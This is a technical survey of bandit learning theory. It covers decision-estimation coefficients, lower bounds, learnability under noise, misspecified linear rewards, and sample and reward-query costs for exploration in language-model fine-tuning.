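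The DEC stays large for the hard neuron max(0, θ·a − 0.9) because θ has many candidates and no action earns a reward under two of them. The earlier count gave N ≈ 5 × 10^8 candidates at d = 320. Suppose f̂ is 0 everywhere. Any p the learner chooses gives some candidate's reward region a probability of at most 1/N. If the opponent picks that candidate, the learner loses almost the full 0.1 and its credit is at most 0.01·γ/N. The DEC therefore stays above roughly 0.05 until γ reaches about 2.5 billion.

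| Rewards | DEC, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| K unrelated actions | K/γ |
| Linear in d features | d/γ |
| Cheating code with K ordinary actions | log₂K/γ |
| Limited by distance in d dimensions | γ^(−1/(d+1)) |
| 1 − max(0, θ·a) | at most d⁴/γ |
| max(0, θ·a − 0.9) | near 0.1 until γ is exponential in d |

A small eluder dimension implies a small DEC. For rewards between 0 and 1, the DEC is at most of order ε + Edim·log²γ/γ + 1/γ for any scale ε, where Edim is the eluder dimension at scale ε of the class of all differences between two functions in F. The cheating code and the flipped neuron show that the converse is false.

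### What no learner can avoid

The same game also gives lower bounds, which hold for every algorithm. The argument for K unrelated actions shows the main idea. Suppose there are a million actions and 10^8 rounds, and the noise has standard deviation 1. In the first of two possible worlds, action 1 earns 0.0125 and all others earn 0. A learner that takes action 1 in less than half of the rounds in this world loses at least 625,000.

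If the learner takes action 1 more often than that, the other actions share fewer than 5 × 10^7 trials, so at least one of them gets at most about 50. In the second world, that action earns 0.025 and everything else stays the same. The average of 50 scores is uncertain by 0.14, so the learner can't reliably tell which world it is in and keeps neglecting the best action. Foster and Rakhlin calculate that it loses at least √(KT)/32, or about 310,000, in one of the two worlds.

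The argument here uses only how often, on average, the learner takes each action in the first world. These frequencies determine both its regret there and how well it can distinguish that world from others. A lower-bound proof can therefore treat them as the probabilities p in a game where f̂ is the first world and the opponent chooses the second world as f.

In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, the DEC compares whole distributions of scores instead of average rewards, because the noise itself may carry information. It replaces the squared difference in rewards with the squared Hellinger distance between distributions. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, that is about a quarter of the squared difference in means, as long as the difference is at most 1, so the examples above change only by constants. With this definition, the paper proves that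 every algorithm has regret of at least the order of

min over γ of ( T·DEC + γ )

on some problem in the class, whereas E2D achieves the minimum of T·DEC + γ·Est.

*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) lists three gaps between the two expressions, which are further apart than they look. First, the DEC in the lower bound covers only functions that are very close to the reference f̂ everywhere, and this restricted class can be much easier to learn than F. Second, the lower bound requires f̂ to belong to F, while the upper bound also allows f̂ to be an average of functions in F. The third gap is the factor Est.

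Foster and colleagues close the first two with a different form of the game, the constrained DEC. Instead of paying for information, the opponent has a fixed limit on it:

min over p, max over f, of the average loss under p, where f may differ from f̂ by at most ε² in average squared distance

After T rounds, a learner can't distinguish functions whose average squared distance is much below 1/T, so ε = √(1/T) is roughly the smallest distance it can detect. Up to logarithmic factors, every algorithm has regret of at least T times the constrained DEC at this ε, and an improved version of E2D has regret of at most T times the constrained DEC at ε = √(Est/T).

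The constrained DEC can also give much better upper bounds. Foster and Rakhlin describe a problem with T² ordinary actions and one revealing action, which gives reward 0 but reveals the best action with probability 1/√T. A learner can find the best action by taking the revealing action about √T times, which is 10,000 times if T is 10^8. The constrained DEC leads to regret of order √T, up to logarithms, while the original bound is of order T^(3/4) for every choice of γ, or a million for the same T. The original DEC gives information a fixed weight relative to regret, so a learner can't take full advantage of an action that can reveal the best action in one step. Even so, Foster and Rakhlin prefer the original DEC for designing algorithms, because it is simpler to work with and the two forms agree on most classes they study.

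A related version of the coefficient applies when only the final choice matters. The learner then picks one distribution for exploring and another for its final action, so trying a cheating action uses up a trial but carries no other penalty.

The third gap remains open, and it can be large. If the DEC is D/γ, the lower bound is of order √(DT) and the upper bound is of order √(DT·log|F|). When a finite set F approximates all possible reward functions, log|F| is about K for K unrelated actions and about d for linear rewards with d features. The best possible regret for unrelated actions is √(KT), which matches the lower bound, while for linear rewards it is d√T, which matches the upper bound. A class of 1,000 unrelated actions and a linear class with 1,000 features have the same DEC up to a constant, but the first takes about 10^5 trials to reach an average loss of 0.1, and the second can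 take 10^8 if it has enough actions. The linear class can take longer because the learner chooses among far more actions, some of which line up with the errors in its estimated weights.

### Why no combinatorial dimension decides learnability

Classification has a simpler theory. A class of classifiers is learnable exactly when its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is finite, and that dimension roughly determines how much data is needed. Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, ask whether bandit problems have a similar dimension. They call a function class learnable if, for any accuracy ε and failure probability δ, a fixed number of trials is enough to find an action within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever function in the class is the true one. The smallest such number is the query complexity.

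The usual dimensions in learning theory have a property called finite character. To prove that such a dimension is at least d, it is enough to exhibit finitely many actions and the rewards that functions in the class give them. The eluder dimension has this property. The earlier list of eight feature values, each with a weight that fits all the earlier ones but not the next, proves that the eluder dimension of that class is at least 8 without considering any other action.

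Brukhim and colleagues prove that no dimension of finite character can determine whether a bandit class is learnable. If such a dimension is at least d for some class, a finite set of actions is enough to show it. The proof picks an action outside this set and changes its reward under each function to encode the number of that function's best action. With a million actions, for example, a reward of 0.437210 could mean that action 437,210 is the best. The rewards in the finite set are unchanged, so the dimension is still at least d. But the learner now needs at most two trials, one to read the number and one to check that the action with that number is better than the informative action. Since d can be arbitrarily large, a large dimension does not imply that learning takes many trials.

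The construction is the cheating code with all 20 digits encoded in one reward, so it depends on exact scores. A simpler change makes these dimensions a poor guide to the number of trials needed, even when scores are noisy. If the chosen action earns 1 under every function, it is always the best and the learner needs no trials, yet the finite set still makes the dimension at least d. Nothing similar can happen in classification, where knowing the label of one example perfectly doesn't help with the others.

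Even when a few trials are enough to find the best action, choosing them can take too much computation to be practical. Brukhim and colleagues construct a class with 2^(n+1) + 1 actions in which two trials are enough. The first action's reward encodes a logical formula with n variables. If the formula has a solution, the reward of the action corresponding to its first solution encodes the best action. To know what to try second, the learner has to solve the formula, and no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every formula unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Deciding what to try is the only difficulty in this class, since there are fast algorithms for fitting a function to data, predicting rewards and finding the best action of a known function.

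### Noise can change one trial into infinitely many

Brukhim and colleagues also give an example in which any amount of noise makes learning impossible. There are infinitely many actions, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the best action is number i, it earns 1, action 0 earns 1/(2i), and all others earn 0. With exact scores, one trial of action 0 identifies i. With noisy scores, i is harder to identify the larger it is, because action 0's rewards for neighboring values of i get closer together. The rewards for i = 1,000 and i = 1,001 differ by 5 × 10^(−7), which takes about 4 × 10^12 trials to detect if the noise has standard deviation 1. Trying the actions one by one would find action 1,000 sooner, but because the list never ends, no fixed number of trials is enough for every i.

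In a finite version with K actions besides action 0, action 0 earns i/(4K), where i is the number of the best action. The best action earns 1 and the others earn ½. When the noise has standard deviation 1, the query complexity is of order K^(2/3), up to logarithms. The best strategy tries action 0 often enough to narrow the candidates down to about K^(2/3), then tests those directly. With a million actions, this takes on the order of 10,000 trials, compared with a million for direct tests alone. If scores were exact, a single trial of action 0 would be enough.

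According to the theorem, one trial is also enough once the noise variance falls below about K^(−2/3). This threshold appears far too high. For a million actions, it allows a standard deviation of roughly 0.01, but neighbouring values of i/(4K) differ by only 2.5 × 10^(−7), so a single score would leave tens of thousands of candidates. One trial suffices when the noise is small compared with that spacing. This is consistent with a separate theorem by Brukhim and colleagues, which shows that for finite classes and finitely many actions, noise well below the gaps between possible rewards does not increase the number of trials, though it slightly raises the chance of failure.

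A learner that finds the best action in as few trials as possible may have to accept high regret. For any d, Brukhim and colleagues construct a class with query complexity between d and 80d in which informative actions earn much less than the best one. Any learner that can find the best action within T trials has regret of at least d/128 on some function in the class. An ordinary optimistic learner has regret of at most 8√(2T log T) on the same class, which is lower when T is not much larger than d and d is large (at least in the tens of millions, with these constants). The optimistic learner keeps its regret low by avoiding the informative, low-reward actions, so it may still not know which action is best after T rounds.

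This conflict concerns how fast the learner reaches each goal. Hanneke and Yang showed in 2023 that the same classes are learnable under both goals. If a fixed number of trials is enough to find a nearly best action, some learner also has regret that grows more slowly than T, and vice versa.

### A number that works under arbitrary noise

For exact scores, even the question of whether a class is learnable may have no answer. Hanneke and Yang found a class for which the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. Hanneke and Wang (2024), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits*, show that the question becomes simpler if the learner has to cope with every kind of noise that averages out to zero and keeps scores between 0 and 1. Learnability then depends on the generalized maximin volume

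V(α) = max over p, min over f in F, of the probability that an action drawn from p is within α of the best under f

The learner chooses one distribution p over actions before it sees any scores, and V(α) is the highest probability of drawing a good action that it can guarantee. A base model's distribution over responses is one possible p, though usually not the best one. For K unrelated actions, V is 1/K, since no distribution can give every action a higher probability. For linear rewards where the actions and weights fill the unit ball in d dimensions, V is at least of order α^d for fixed d. If exactly one action in an infinite list earns a reward, V is 0.

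The reciprocal 1/V is a fractional covering number. It is the smallest total weight we can give to the actions so that, under each function in F, the good actions have a total weight of at least 1. If there are three actions and each of three functions makes a different pair of them good, a weight of ½ on each action is enough, so 1/V is 1.5. A list of actions that included a good one for every function would need two actions.

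Hanneke and Wang prove that a class is learnable under arbitrary noise exactly when V(α) is above 0 for every α between 0 and 1. When this condition holds, the learner can draw about log(2/δ)/V(α/2) actions from p and test each on the order of 1/α² times, up to a logarithmic factor. The drawn actions very probably include a good one.

For the other direction, suppose a learner can name a good action after T trials with probability 1 − δ, and that all scores are 0 or 1. Run this learner, but replace every score with a fair coin flip. Whatever the true function is, the T flips match the scores it would have produced with probability 2^(−T). The learner then names a good action with probability at least 1 − δ. The distribution of the action it names therefore guarantees a chance of at least (1 − δ)·2^(−T) under every function, so V(α) is at least that large. Rearranged,

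T ≥ log₂( (1 − δ) / V(α) )

This does not contradict the theorem of Brukhim and colleagues, because V is not a dimension of finite character. An extra action that earns 1 under every function raises V to 1, and no finite set of other actions can rule out such an action, so calculating V requires considering all actions at once. V also decides learnability only when the noise can be arbitrary. In the infinite example where action 0 earns 1/(2i), V is 0, yet one exact score is enough to learn, because it can carry any number of digits. The coin-flip argument works because a score of 0 or 1 carries at most one binary digit.

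Learnable classes with the same V can require different numbers of trials. The lower bound grows with log(1/V) and the upper bound with 1/V, and Hanneke and Wang show that every rate in between occurs for some class. For the fastest rate, they arrange actions in a binary tree. An action on the path to the best one earns ⅓ if the path continues to the left and ⅔ if it continues to the right, and actions off the path earn 0. If the tree has 2^20 endpoints, a learner that chooses each test based on the last result can follow the path in 20 tests, each repeated to average out the noise. A list of tests fixed in advance would need at least one action for each of the 2^19 (about half a million) lowest forks to be sure of identifying the best endpoint.

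The cheating code also has a V of 2^(−20) if the best ordinary action may be the only one with a reward. The lower bound of about 20 trials matches the code's 20 tests, apart from repetitions. Removing the cheating actions leaves V unchanged, but the learner then has to search through about half a million actions on average, even when scores are exact.

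## Rewards that are only approximately linear

Most of the guarantees so far need realizability, which for linear rewards means that every article's reward is exactly a weighted sum of its features. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, write that realizability is never true in practice. The usual way to relax it is to allow an error of up to ε, called the misspecification level. Some weights θ must then satisfy

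|f*(a) − θ·φ(a)| ≤ ε  for every action a

On rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 sounds harmless. If there are enough features, however, it can make them useless.

### Hiding the best action

Suppose each of a million articles has 5,600 features. A coin flip sets each feature to +1 or −1, and dividing by √5600 gives every feature vector length 1. The inner product of two vectors is then the average of 5,600 random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, it lies outside the range from −0.1 to 0.1 with probability at most 2e^(−28). There are about 5 × 10^11 pairs of articles, so the expected number of pairs outside the range is at most 0.7. Since this is below 1, some outcome of the coin flips gives every pair an inner product between −0.1 and 0.1.

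Let one hidden article a* earn 1 and all the others earn 0. If we set θ = φ(a*), the linear function gives 1 for the hidden article and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other article, so the reward is linear to within 0.1. But the same features would fit equally well whichever article earned the 1, so they don't help the learner find it. The learner must still search for one rewarding article among a million, which takes about 500,000 trials on average and nearly a million if it is unlucky.

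If the reward were exactly linear with these weights, the other articles would typically earn about 0.013 above or below zero. From 5,600 such rewards (for articles with linearly independent features), the learner could calculate θ and correctly rate the hidden article 1 without trying it. The approximation error is large enough to replace all these small rewards with 0, which removes the only clues.

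The same features are still good enough for prediction, where one wrong prediction in a million articles hardly matters. In ordinary regression, the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so the average squared error due to misspecification stays around ε² regardless of the number of features.

### Are good features enough?

The construction comes from *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, where Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang use it for sequences of decisions. Twenty left-or-right choices, for example, lead to one of about a million endpoints, and only one endpoint earns a reward. They prove that the number of attempts a learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of choices, even if it knows where every choice leads and its features predict the value of every position to within a small error. If the features predict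 these values exactly, a polynomial number of attempts is enough. They also note that almost any random choice of features makes the problem hard.

Two replies followed in November 2019. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, accept the negative result but show that a less demanding goal is cheap to reach. Their learner picks a small set of actions that covers all directions in feature space, tries each one once, fits the weights by least squares and takes the action with the highest estimate. With exact scores and at most 4d·log log d + 16 trials, it finds an action whose reward falls short of the best by no more than about

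2ε(1 + √(2d))

The number of actions does not appear in either expression.

The factor √d appears because approximation errors can add up across features. Suppose that each of 100 articles has a different coordinate vector as its features and earns 0.01 more than the linear function predicts. After trying all of them, the learner's estimate of every weight is 0.01 too high. For an article with the value 0.1 for all 100 features, these errors add up to 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is ε√d with ε = 0.01 and d = 100. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.01, and repeated trials would shrink it further. Approximation errors may all have the same sign, and repeating the trials doesn't reduce them. The bound also has a factor of 2 because the learner may both overrate the action it picks and underrate the best one.

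A much smaller shortfall is out of reach in general. Lattimore and colleagues prove that, for some feature vectors, guaranteeing a shortfall below δ takes at least

½ · exp( (d−1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

trials. For d = 10,000, this is about 130,000 trials if δ is 10ε and more than 10^21 if δ is 5ε. Once δ reaches ε√d, here 100ε, the formula gives less than one trial.

The table shows these results for 100 features and a million actions. The last row uses the coin-flip construction. With only 100 features, its inner products can be as large as 0.74, so the hidden reward must be smaller to keep the error within ε.

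| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε√d | 0.1 | 1 |
| Guaranteed shortfall after about 630 trials | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Reward the construction can hide | 0.013 | 0.13 |

With ε = 0.01, about 630 trials are enough to find an action within 0.30 of the best. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee is uninformative, because its bound is at least 1 and no action can fall short by more than that. The features may still be useful, since the construction can hide a reward of only 0.13. For a problem of this size, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 20, so ε√d describes how the shortfall grows with d but doesn't predict its size precisely.

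The second reply, *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019), explains why the two results are compatible. It adapts the argument behind the eluder dimension for linear rewards. The learner repeatedly tries the action on which the remaining linear functions differ most, and finds a nearly best action within 3d·log(1 + 1/(dε²)) trials if ε√d is small. The hard examples require ε√d to be at least √(8 log K), or about 10.5 for a million actions. Features that contain no information about the reward can reach an error of that size. A small error is therefore evidence of useful features only if there are few features, since 5,600 random ones can get within 0.1 of any reward with a single rewarding article.

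Du and colleagues cite both replies as showing that their lower bound depends on ε and d in the right way. The only remaining difference is one of emphasis, over whether a loss of order ε√d counts as success.

### Small errors can reverse the learned weights

With noisy scores, Lattimore and colleagues obtain regret of order

√( dT·log(KT) ) + εT√d·log T

The second term grows in proportion to T, so the bound on the average loss no longer falls to zero.

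Their learner works when the set of available actions is fixed. When the set changes with the context, LinUCB can do far worse than this bound, however small ε is. In their example, the true weights are (½, −½). In each round of the first half, only one action is available, and its features alternate between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). The linear function predicts rewards of ε/2 and −ε/2, but approximation errors of size ε make the actual rewards −ε/2 and ε/2. The learner therefore fits weights close to (−½, ½), with both signs wrong.

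In the second half, the learner has to choose between an action with features (2, 1), which earns ½, and one with features (0, 0), which earns 0. It estimates the first at about −½ and, if its margins have shrunk enough, takes the second in every round. That action earns the 0 that the learner predicted, so the learner never sees a score inconsistent with its weights.

Lattimore and colleagues correct this by widening each margin by the largest error in the estimate that errors of size ε in past scores could have caused. In the example, this adds about 3 to the rating of the first action, so the learner tries it. The correction requires knowing ε, and they left open whether a learner could manage without knowing it. According to *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026), Foster and others found a method in 2020 that doesn't require knowing ε.

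### When the factor √d disappears

Without further assumptions, *Interactive Machine Learning* still gives a lower bound of order ε√d on the loss per round. Several kinds of extra structure avoid this loss.

One condition depends only on the features. Suppose they are topic shares, so that an article might be 30% sport and 70% politics, and the learner can try one pure article for each topic. Every estimate is then a weighted average of scores the learner has seen. Each of those scores is within ε of the linear approximation, so their average is too. The rated article's own score may also differ from the approximation by up to ε, so each estimate is off by at most 2ε, and the chosen action falls short of the best by at most 4ε. With 100 topics and ε = 0.01, that is 0.04 instead of 0.30. A learner can check this condition before its first trial. The construction with random signs violates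 it, because most of its articles are not averages of a few others.

Other conditions concern the unknown rewards. Liu and colleagues let the linear function's error at each action be at most ρ times the gap between that action's reward and the best action's. The function may then be badly wrong about poor actions but must be exact for the best one. If ρ is at most of order 1/√d, regret is again of order √T, so the average loss falls to zero. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, 2024) gives an algorithm with optimal bounds for errors of this type.

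This condition moves √d into the limit on ρ. The hidden-action example has the right form, with ρ equal to 0.1, because the linear function is exact at a* and wrong by at most 0.1 at articles whose rewards are 1 lower. The example is hard because 0.1 is well above 1/√5600, or about 0.013.

The same threshold appears when the best action beats every other by at least some gap Δ. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, show that efficient learning is then possible when ε is below about Δ/√d and impossible above it, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 features (d = 100) and ε = 0.01, the best action would have to beat the others by roughly 0.1 for efficient learning to be possible.

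Large errors can be harmless if they never change which action looks best. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) describes problems in which a linear fit ranks the right action first, no matter which actions supplied the data. For example, suppose each article has one feature z between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of z². Every linear function without an offset is wrong by at least about 0.17 somewhere, but a fit to any articles with positive z has a positive weight and so picks the highest z. For such problems, the regret bound depends on the gap between the best action and the others, not on the size of the error. The hidden-action problem does not meet this condition, because any fit to data without that action has all weights equal to 0.

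Sparsity, where only s of the d weights are nonzero, helps only to a limited extent. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, reduce the shortfall to order ε, but the number of trials is of order (1/ε)^s times the number of ways to choose s features from d. For three features out of 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 1.6 × 10^11 trials, more than it would take to try all million articles. They also prove that a shortfall much below sε requires a number of trials exponential in s, while a shortfall of order sε takes only polynomially many.

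A different benchmark can also make the hidden action irrelevant, as smooth regret does. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the learner with a target that multiplies each action's starting probability by e^(η·reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the starting distribution is uniform over a million actions and η is 5, the target takes the hidden action about once in 7,000 rounds. The paper's guarantee requires a known misspecification level and gives little information about how far the learner is from the best action.

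### Errors on actions the learner never tries

If no linear function fits the observed scores to within the noise, the learner knows that its model is wrong and can add features or widen its margins. In the hidden-action example, the learner gets no such warning, because after thousands of zeros, weights of 0 fit every score perfectly and the linear model predicts 0 for the untried articles too.

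A learner that knows ε = 0.1 can avoid this false confidence by widening its margins by ε√d. With 5,600 features, that is 7.5, which exceeds the whole range of rewards, so the learner can rule out an article only by trying it. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) concludes that if the learner has no upper limit on the error, the features cannot reduce the number of trials needed to identify good actions with confidence. A learner that doesn't know ε can still have low regret, but it cannot tell how large its loss might be, because the regret bound depends on ε.

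Trials reveal a model's errors on the actions the learner tries, but not on those it skips because their features predict low rewards. Occasionally trying actions at random partly fixes this. With 300 random trials, the learner has a 95% chance of testing at least one member of any given group that makes up 1% of the catalogue, but only a 0.03% chance of testing one particular article in a million.

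## A language model as a bandit: reward queries and samples drawn

A learner with a catalogue can look up the features of every article, even if it can try only a few. With a language model there is no list to search, and the learner finds out about a response, including its features, by having the model write it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, build this restriction into a bandit model of language-model training. The reward of response y to prompt x is linear in d features, θ·φ(x, y). (Strictly, only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt has to be linear.)

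Learning uses two separate resources, reward queries and samples. A sample is one response that the model writes, whether or not anyone scores it. Samples are often much easier to get than scores from a person or a proof checker, so it can make sense to write a thousand drafts and have only a few scored.

### A target that stays near the base model

In this model, the learner doesn't look for the single best response. It trains the language model to maximise

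average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the base model and π the trained model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over responses y that the trained model writes. It is 0 if the two models are identical. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and training raises this to 90% without changing how either kind of answer is worded. The divergence is then 0.9·log 9 + 0.1·log(1/9), or about 1.76. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.09, while the average reward rises by 0.8 if correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0.

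The policy that maximises this objective, the target policy, has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(f*(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x), the average of e^(f*/β) over the base model's responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The coverage coefficient C is the largest value of π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over all prompts and responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, C can't exceed e^(1/β). For β = 0.05, the bound is e^20, or about 5 × 10^8.

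If correct responses earn 1, all others earn 0, and the base model's correct responses have total probability p, then C is about 1/p unless p is extremely small. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a C of about 100, even if it never words the solution the same way twice. Good but imperfect responses also keep C down. If half of the base model's responses earn 0.9 and the rest almost always earn 0, an extremely rare response that earns 1 raises C only to about 15. But C is defined by the worst prompt, so one very hard prompt can make it enormous for a model that does well on all the others.

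The table gives the coefficient for β = 0.05 when the reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for all others. The last column is the target policy's advantage over the base model after subtracting the penalty.

| Base model's probability of a correct response | Coverage coefficient | Target policy's probability of a correct response | Advantage over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^3 | 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.65 |
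| 1 in 10^6 | 10^6 | 99.8% | 0.31 |
| 1 in 10^9 | 3 × 10^8 | 33% | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10^12 | 5 × 10^8 | 0.05% | 0.00002 |

The last row shows a weakness of the benchmark. Making a response of probability p nearly certain carries a penalty of β·log(1/p), which exceeds the maximum reward of 1 once p is below e^(−20), or about 2 × 10^(−9). The target policy then rarely produces the response, so a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing by this measure. Smooth regret had the same problem with a single good article in a large catalogue.

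A smaller β makes the benchmark harder to match. With β = 0.02, the target policy almost always gives the one-in-10^12 response, and its advantage over the base model is 0.45. But the coverage coefficient rises to 10^12. Matching the benchmark now requires finding a response that has almost no effect on it at larger β, and this takes a very large number of samples.

### Online DPO and XPO

Online DPO (direct preference optimization) is about the simplest way to train on new scores. In the version that Foster and colleagues analyse, the learner repeatedly fits the weights θ to the reward differences seen so far, reweights the base model by e^(θ·φ/β), samples two responses to the next prompt from the reweighted model, and receives a score for each.

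This is passive exploration, because nothing steers the model towards kinds of response it hasn't tried. If correct responses have probability one in a million, the first scores are almost certainly all 0. The fitted weights then stay at 0, so the learner keeps sampling from the base model and needs about a million scores before its first success. Foster and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Xie and others that the number of reward queries can be of the order of the coverage coefficient, even with few features.

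Xie and others also proposed XPO (exploratory preference optimization), which adds a bonus to the training objective. The bonus favours models that give low probability to responses the base model has already written, so training pushes towards something new. XPO needs about

d² / ε²

reward queries to come within ε of the target policy, up to logarithms and whatever the coverage. For ten features and ε = 0.1 that is 10^4, the same figure as for linear rewards in a catalogue.

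The training step is the hard part because the bonus makes the objective nonconvex, so following its slope downhill may not lead to the minimum. Xie and others left open whether an efficient method exists. Foster and colleagues prove that none exists for this class of models if the randomized exponential time hypothesis holds. This is a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness.

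Their theorem covers every algorithm that gets scores only for responses drawn from reweighted models of the form π₀·e^(θ·φ/β). No such algorithm can use a number of reward queries polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε while running in time polynomial in d, e^(1/β) and 1/ε. In the proof, each response represents one clause of a logical formula, and the weights θ represent a true or false value for each variable. A reweighted model produces a useless empty response almost every time unless its weights satisfy a large share of the clauses, and finding such weights is the logic problem that makes the task hard.

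Changing the training loss can't avoid this limit as long as the learner sends the resulting model's outputs straight to the scorer. The theorem doesn't cover a learner that inspects drafts first and discards most of them unscored.

### A hidden response

Inspecting drafts saves scores, but the learner still has to draw the drafts. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework either queries the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses or draws at least a constant times

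min( e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C )

samples. An eighth of all responses is out of the question for a language model, which has about 10^94 possible responses of 20 tokens. The bound holds even if the learner can sample from any reweighted model as easily as from the base model.

The proof uses a single prompt. The base model outputs a blank response with probability 1 − p and a hidden response y* with probability p. It never outputs the other possible responses. The hidden response has reward 1, and its feature vector is a random unit vector θ*. Every other response has reward 0 and a feature vector of zero, so the reward is exactly linear in the features, with weights θ*. The learner is given the set of possible responses, but not y* or θ*.

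Until the learner finds y*, every sample is blank and every score is 0, so its next attempt can't depend on y* or θ*, and adapting to earlier results doesn't help, as with the ReLU neuron. The learner can pick a response from the list and have it scored, which succeeds with probability 1/(Y − 1) if there are Y responses. Or it can guess weights θ and sample from the reweighted model. Reweighting multiplies the odds of y* by e^(θ·θ*/β), which is e^20 for a perfect guess and β = 0.05. But when the dimension d is large, a guess is usually almost perpendicular to θ*. The inner product θ·θ* exceeds β with probability at most e^(−β²d/2), and otherwise the odds grow by a factor of at most e. Each sample therefore finds y* with probability at most on the order of p + e^(−β²d/2).

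For β = 0.05, the stated bound is weaker than the table suggests. Its second term is e^10, about 22,000. The first term is 3.5 with 1,000 features and reaches e^10 only with 8,000.

Both limits seem to come from the proof rather than the problem. Averaged over random directions, the factor e^(θ·θ*/β) is at most e^(1/(2β²d)), which falls to 1.65 for 400 features. The term e^(1/(2β)) appears because the proof keeps p large enough to give the target policy a value of at least ½. But a learner that misses a one-in-a-million response falls 0.31 short of the target, so by the same argument, a learner that must come within 0.25 needs on the order of a million samples.

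This bound also applies to XPO, although XPO needs few scores. Computing its training objective requires the probabilities of responses under each reweighted model. Those probabilities depend on Z, and therefore on the features of responses that the learner may never have observed.

### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses few scores and draws a number of samples proportional to C. It works in two phases and draws all its samples from the base model.

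In the first phase, the learner collects a small set of informative pairs. For each new prompt, it draws pairs of responses and calculates the difference v between their features. A pair counts as new if √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) is above a threshold ν, where Σ records the directions covered so far, as in LinUCB. If the pair is new, the learner has both responses scored, updates Σ and goes on to the next prompt. Otherwise, it discards the pair without asking for scores.

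New pairs soon run out. Each one multiplies the determinant of Σ by more than 1 + ν², but after n pairs that determinant can have grown by a factor of at most (1 + 4n/(λd))^d if Σ starts as λ times the identity matrix. With ten features, λ = 1 and ν = 0.5, no more than about 200 pairs can ever count as new, whether the learner draws a thousand pairs or a billion. (The algorithm itself uses a much lower threshold, which allows more pairs.)

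Coverage determines how many samples the learner must draw before it can stop. If the target policy writes some kind of response 10% of the time, the base model writes it with probability at least 0.1/C. So if the learner draws a large multiple of C pairs from the base model and sees nothing new, the target policy rarely writes anything new either.

The second phase uses the estimated rewards. In each round, the learner

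1. fits θ to all the reward differences so far;
2. has the base model write a comparison response y′ to a new prompt;
3. draws a response y from the base model, reweighted by e^(estimated advantage of y over y′, divided by β);
4. has both responses scored.

For step 3, SpannerSampling uses rejection sampling. It draws a draft from the base model, keeps it with a probability proportional to its weight, and otherwise draws another. This takes on the order of C drafts, provided that no response's weight is greatly overestimated. If the estimate wrongly gave a very rare response a high reward, the learner could need far more than C drafts to draw it. SpannerSampling therefore sets the estimated advantage to 0 for any pair that still counts as new. For all other pairs, the choice of ν keeps the estimate's error to at most β with high probability, so the weights are wrong by a factor of at most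 e.

With a maximum reward of 1 and leaving out logarithms, the two costs are

reward queries ≲ d² / ( β · min(ε, β) )

samples ≲ (C/β²) · (reward queries)²

The number of reward queries doesn't depend on coverage. For d = 10 and β = ε = 0.05, it is 40,000. If ε is smaller than β, it grows like 1/(βε) instead of 1/ε², so lowering ε to 0.01 raises it to 200,000, compared with a million for XPO.

In the same example with ε = 0.05, the bound on samples is much larger than the bound on reward queries, at about 6 × 10^11 times C. That comes to 6 × 10^17 samples if correct responses have probability one in a million, and 3 × 10^20 if C is e^20. The learner would also need 16 million prompts. Foster and colleagues describe the number of prompts as slightly larger than the number of reward queries, but in their formulas it is larger by a factor of 1/β², which is 400 here.

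Scoring every sampled response takes fewer scores than SpannerSampling when correct responses are not very rare. If one response in 1,000 is correct, a passive learner finds its first correct response after about 1,000 scores. By these formulas, SpannerSampling starts to save scores when correct responses are rarer than about one in 40,000, and its sample bound then exceeds 10^16. It is an open question whether a better algorithm or analysis can reduce the factor in front of C. For now, the result proves that good coverage makes efficient exploration possible in principle, but it is not a practical training recipe.

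The algorithm also needs samples after training, because it returns a procedure that draws drafts from the base model and filters them, not a network with new weights. Each answer takes on the order of C drafts.

### What the features have to reveal

Foster and colleagues note that their linear model describes a network whose layers are frozen except the last, and they cite some evidence that fine-tuning a whole network behaves similarly. Such a network can have thousands of features. With d = 4,000 features and β = 0.05, d²/β² is 6.4 billion reward queries. If the reward also has separate weights for each position in a response of H tokens, the number of features becomes dH, which multiplies the reward queries by H².

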